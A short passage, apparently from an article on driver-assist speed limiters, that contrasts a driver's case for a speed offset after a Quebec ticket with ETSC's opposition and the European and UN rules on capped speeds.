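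The speeding ticket that Lambert apparently received in Quebec shows how far apart the two sides remain. The offset he wants back would have allowed about 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. He considers this moderate, writing in Electrek that "nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone" when traffic flows at 60. ETSC would see a car designed to do 65 there as part of the problem. Since November, the European version would allow him no more than 55.

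Under the original UN rule, the maximum in Magid's car would have dropped to 20 mph automatically, because the car had detected that limit at the school, and he could have set it lower still. Lambert could have set 65 for that one road, with a visual signal that he was over the limit, but the setting would have lapsed at the next lower limit.
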